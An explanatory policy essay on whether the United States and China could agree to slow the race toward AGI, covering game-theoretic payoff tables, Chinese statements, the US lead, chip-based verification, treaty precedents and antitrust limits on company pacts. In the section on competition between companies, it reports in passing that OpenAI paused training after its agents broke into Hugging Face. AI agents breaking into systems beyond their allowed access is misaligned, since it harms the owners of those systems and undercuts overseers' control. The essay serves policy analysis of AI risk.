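Country A does better by racing whatever country B does, getting 10 instead of 5 if B stops and 4 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 5 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop is worth little here, because each country gains by breaking it.

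Now suppose the winner has only a 50% chance of controlling what it builds, and that losing control leaves both countries with a payoff of −10. If either country races, each country's new payoff is the average of its old payoff and −10.

| If control is a coin toss | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −5, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

A now prefers to stop if it expects B to stop, but still prefers to race if it expects B to race, because −3 is better than −5. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping gives A an average payoff of 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) and racing gives −3(1 − *p*), so A should stop when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

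Only *q*, the chance that the winner keeps control, differs between the tables. Racing against a country that has stopped has an expected payoff of 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 5 when *q* is below 75%. At *q* = 70%, A would still prefer that both stop, but it would have to be about 74% sure that B will stop before stopping itself. People who are fairly optimistic about control therefore need much better proof that a rival has stopped. The payoffs are made up, so 75% isn't an estimate of the real threshold. If losing control had a payoff of −100 instead of −10, *q* would have to exceed about 95% for racing against a country that had stopped to be better than stopping too.

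Safety advocates dispute this part of the objection because they think *q* is low. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, replied to Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Much of their disagreement about China follows from this difference.

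The tables also assume that A and B agree about *q*. If B's leaders put it at 90%, B will race, and A will race too once it knows this. Safety advocates therefore have to persuade both governments. A should stop alone only if a race would lower the chance of keeping control far enough, which is possible because two countries in a hurry may take fewer precautions than one with no competitor. For example, if B alone would have a 50% chance of keeping control but a race would lower that to below about 36%, A does better by stopping even though B continues.

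AI-ethics critics instead reject the payoff of 10. If AGI is a vague goal that wastes money, a country that stops keeps its 5 whatever its rival does, while the rival gets less. Stopping alone is then good policy and requires no treaty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable and blames the race on companies chasing market share and investors' money. Even so, a country without models that can break into computers could be at a real disadvantage in cyberattacks. But the loser's payoff of 0 is also an assumption, and nobody has shown that a lead in AI would put one great power at another's mercy.

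### What China says it wants

The Chinese government's published plans emphasize applications. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set adoption targets for intelligent devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields such as science, industry and public services.

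These documents look more like a plan to spread AI through the economy than to win a race to superintelligence. They don't show that China has chosen narrow AI, since agents are usually broad systems with considerable autonomy. Plans can also change, and a government might not publish its most ambitious ones.

China's leading laboratories sound much more like OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that the company's aim was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The state could stop these companies, so its view of *q* matters more than theirs.

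At a meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

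Chinese commentators are suspicious of American calls to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", and an analysis from Fudan University treats Anthropic's safety talk as a way to strengthen its market position. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all called for a slowdown while releasing one leading model after another in September and October. A Chinese official who reads the tables with that record in mind would assign *p* a low value.

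### How long the American lead is

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

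Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, it found a longer gap in hacking skills, which matter more to a government worried about security. All of these figures compare released models. Laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

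Taken at face value, a 93-day lead means that if American companies paused for six months while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would end up about three months ahead. That probably overstates the danger, because matching a model is easier than surpassing it. American officials say Chinese companies catch up largely by distilling American models. If those models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have nothing new to distill. 佘 disputes how much distillation matters, because Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defenses against it. Three months is still far less than the many years Lifland wants, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

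Chip controls could lengthen the US lead over China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends the controls to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

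A longer lead would let the United States pause for longer, but the controls also make an agreement harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to test the recent thaw between the U.S. and Chinese governments. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find much harder to count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy under license as it tries to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

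### Checking an agreement

A country that agreed to limit training would want to know where its rival's chips are and what they are being used for. Chips are the easiest part of training to track. A registry would record each chip's owner and location, starting at the factory. The Chip Security Act, a bill that its sponsor described at a House hearing (U.S. Congress (2025)), would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light.

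Inspectors would then visit data centers, compare the chips with the registry, and check how they are wired together. How hard it is to hide a data center depends on the limit the agreement sets. The table assumes a 100-day training run on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, work at 40% of full speed, and use 1.4 kilowatts with cooling.

| Training compute | Chips needed | Power |
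|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty's ban) | about 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ (Sanders and Casar bill) | about 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ (Aguirre's cap) | about 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt site uses as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes, and satellite images can show its construction. A site that needs 0.4 megawatts could fit on one floor of an office building. An agreement with a lower limit therefore relies more on the registry and on informers.

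Counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute, since the same chips can forecast weather or train an agent. Developers would have to report their training runs, and inspectors would need a way to check the reports. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. An inspector could rerun the training between two snapshots to check whether the declared data and code produce the second from the first. Amodei's plan relies more on people, with outside evaluators working inside each company and seeing nearly everything its employees see. Anthropic has begun to let some evaluators in. China and the United States seem unlikely to give each other's evaluators that kind of access to their best models.

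Inspectors could not keep track of every copy of a model that developers have already released. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. A country could sign an agreement, open its data centers to inspectors and still keep a copy of Ergo or Kimi in a drawer. It would need many chips to run thousands of copies or train a much stronger successor, so an agreement could still limit both. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips that training requires, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

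### A treaty that held and one that failed

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which negotiated it, have not tested a weapon there since. Each could detect a violation from abroad, because an explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust across borders. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. Both superpowers then exploded more bombs underground than they ever had in the air, so the treaty held without stopping weapons development.

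The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the program only in 1992. Foreign governments had found it hard to prove a violation, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

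Governments could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, because a run on 290,000 chips would be hard to hide, much like a bomb test in the atmosphere. A run on 290 chips would be easier to hide, like work inside a vaccine laboratory. Governments would have far more trouble checking the ban on research in Scher and colleagues' draft, since a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads and notebooks. Like the test ban, an agreement that covers only what governments can check might leave room for progress by other routes.

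### Competition between companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so one company can evidently stop alone for a while, at least after a serious scare.

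Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. An extra year or two now, he argued, could greatly reduce the danger. He conceded that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

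Agreeing to slow down is legally difficult because companies that jointly agree to release fewer products are doing what a cartel does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust law might deter even joint testing and sharing of safety information. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives' endorsement of the same essay may not qualify.

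If the companies did make a pact, safety would be a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Altman is right about work a company can do alone, such as testing its own models for longer, but his point doesn't extend to promising a rival to hold back a model. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

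A law that slows every company equally would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby for a law together. That makes the race between American companies much easier to end than the race between countries, which have no legislature above them. A law would also partly answer Karpf's complaint. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and a pact that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader.

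### Attempts at cooperation between states

So far the United States and China have agreed only on steps that demand little of either. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). In November, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. Neither agreement limits what AI systems anyone may train. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. This is a sensible way to raise *p* if developers have about an even chance of controlling the AI they build and China shares that view, but if Chinese leaders expect to control what they build, they will use the pause to catch up.

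Smaller countries have tried to move ahead without the United States and China. On November 9, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut systems down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA finds the text too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

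The Paris Call is weak evidence about whether states could agree to give up AGI, because nobody asked them to. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), aims for advanced AI that is "widely available to all" and describes adoption as an unprecedented source of progress. The Call does show that two of the leading laboratories will sign a common text on shutdown and testing when it requires little of them.

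British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the governments that stayed out of the Paris Call. But they would have to accept its wording, and on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.
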